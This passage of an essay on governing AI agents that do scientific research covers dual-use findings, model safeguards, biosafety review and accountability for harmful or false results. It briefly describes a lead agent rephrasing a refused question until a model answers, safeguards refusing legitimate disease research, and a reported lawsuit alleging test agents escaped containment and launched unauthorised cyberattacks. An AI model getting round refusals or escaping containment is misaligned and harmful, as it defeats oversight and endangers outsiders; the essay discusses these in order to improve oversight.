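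Some results are dangerous because they are correct, so checking for correctness is not enough. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it proposed tens of thousands, including known nerve agents. When agents both produce and review the research, the system has no step for considering whether the work should go ahead unless a person adds one.

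Safeguards in the models provide some protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with a "High" capability for serious harm until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. Both versions of GPT-6.2 are rated "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes. Such a model may refuse part of a task, or the company may restrict who can use it for certain work. But OpenAI's own leaders decide when the risk is low enough, and the company has been rewriting its safety rules since August.

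These safeguards can also obstruct legitimate research. An agent studying an infectious disease might refuse a reasonable question that resembles a dangerous one. The harness should record the refusal and send it to a qualified person. If the lead agent instead rewrites the question until a model answers, it may unintentionally defeat the safeguard. Someone should also review the whole plan, because a sub-agent sees only its own brief and can't judge how the parts combine.

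Controls can cover laboratories and data as well as models. Anyone who runs an *open-weight* model, whose files are free to download, can remove its safeguards. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore also suggest controlling access to laboratories, materials and equipment, since physical harm depends on them. Google DeepMind notes that access to sensitive virus and genetic data is often restricted, and calls for secure ways to let agents analyse such data while recording what the agents do.

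Laboratories provide another check, since many institutions require a biosafety committee to approve experiments with dangerous microbes. The same requirement should apply when an agent designed the experiment. The safety agent in the Tokyo physics laboratory would be a poor substitute for the committee, because the harm from a mistake with a microbe could spread far beyond the equipment.

For most diseases, the risk is much lower. A search for approved drugs that might treat macular degeneration, for example, needs no work on dangerous microbes. The person who sets the goal can rule out such work at the start and require the run to stop if its plan changes. Legislators are also considering the problem. In September, OpenAI endorsed AB 1864, a California bill on safeguards against biological threats that involve AI.

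### Who answers for a harmful or false result

Suppose the run on disease X publishes a report that wrongly recommends an approved drug, and a patient who follows it becomes ill. The agents can't be held accountable, because they have no reputation or money to lose. The person or institution that released the report should be held accountable first, since they chose to publish it and could have had someone check it. This matches most journals' rules on authorship.

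Builders of research systems generally agree that people should remain responsible for the published work. Jha and colleagues make the manuscript's owner accountable for its claims, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave decisions about correctness, novelty and publication to people. Responsibility can also extend to others, since a laboratory is responsible for the safety of the experiments it runs, and a doctor for deciding to prescribe a drug.

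The company that made the model is most open to blame when its agents do something that a user could neither foresee nor prevent. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over agents that the company itself was testing. The state alleges that the agents escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorised cyberattacks (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). It also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*) and of obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

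A court has yet to decide these allegations. The case may help clarify what a developer owes to outsiders when its own tests go wrong. It is less likely to settle who is liable when a customer uses a model to write a false medical paper, because the customer then chooses the goal and decides whether to publish. Developers also face new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit them.

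Naming a responsible person doesn't make a result safer if that person can't check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira call such a person "a signature rather than a safeguard". They released their agents' work before reviewing all of it, and accept that any errors will be attached to their names. They also propose labelling every claim to show whether a program, an agent or a person has checked it, or whether it has only been covered by a sampling audit. A reader could then use a machine-checked theorem and ignore an unread claim about a drug.

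The labels help only if someone keeps them up to date. Before a run starts, its owner should therefore name the people who can stop it, approve publication, and correct or withdraw the report. That last job can continue for years after the agents finish.
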